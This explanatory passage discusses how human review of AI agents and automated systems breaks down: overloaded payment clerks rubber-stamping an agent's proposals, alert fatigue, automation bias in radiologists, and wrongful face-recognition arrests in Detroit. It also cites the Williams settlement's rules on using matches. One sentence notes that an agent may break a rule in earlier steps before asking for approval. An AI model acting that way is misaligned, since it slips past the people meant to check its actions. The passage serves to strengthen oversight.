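Escalation works only if the person who receives a case has time to examine it. In the earlier batch of 1,000 payments, the gate sent 200 to a clerk. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours. If the company processes ten times as many payments with the same clerk working the same hours, the clerk has 30 seconds for each review.

The approval record looks the same whether or not the clerk is rushed, but a rushed review gives less protection. If a rushed clerk catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, about 26 rather than 9 of the 44 wrong payments in the original 200 will get past review. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer who has a lot of context to review and little time may just rubber-stamp the agent's proposal. They also note that the agent may have broken a rule in earlier steps, before it asks for approval.

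In a review of earlier studies, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alerts didn't matter for the patient. But people who dismiss most warnings for good reasons can easily dismiss an important one too. Half the flags from the checker in the earlier example were false alarms, so it could create the same problem.

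Reviewers can also trust the system too much. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes overreliance as users trusting an LLM's output so much that they fail to verify it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured a similar effect in 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

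Reading a scan takes more judgement than comparing two account numbers, so the effect on a clerk may be smaller. The result still suggests showing the reviewer the evidence before the agent's conclusion. A clerk could see the invoice, the purchase order and the bank's response, record a decision, and only then see the 98% confidence score. This conflicts somewhat with AISVS item 7.5.2, under which the screen should show a confidence score or a summary of the reasoning for important decisions, though the software could show the score after the clerk decides.

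The company can test its reviewers by adding a few invoices with known errors to the queue and measuring the share they catch. If that share falls as the queue gets longer, the company can hire more reviewers, send fewer cases to review, or replace some reviews with look-ups.

### Face recognition and arrests in Detroit

Police who use face recognition make a similar decision, and a wrongful arrest is hard to undo. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he hadn't committed. Software had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photo of him. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams out of a set of six photos. The police held him for about 30 hours.

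A strong match is weak evidence when the software searches many faces. Suppose it compares an image with a million photos and wrongly matches one in 100,000. It will return about ten innocent people. Even if the thief is also among the results, each person on the list has only about a one-in-eleven chance of being the thief, unless something else distinguishes them.

The photo line-up added little because it wasn't independent of the software. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then looked for the person who most resembled that man. The same kind of error can occur even when the witness saw the crime. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after face-recognition software matched her and the victim picked her from a photo line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

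Under the 2024 settlement in Williams v. City of Detroit, police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. They also may not hold a line-up without independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime, such as phone records that place the suspect at the scene. The settlement also required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

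No match score is high enough to justify an arrest by itself under these rules, so the police don't have to choose a threshold for arrests. They can still use a match as a lead. The rules also go further in one way than the two-person check in the EU AI Act, because they require evidence beyond the match. Two officers who compare the same pair of photos may both mistake a lookalike for the suspect, but phone records could show that the lookalike was somewhere else at the time.
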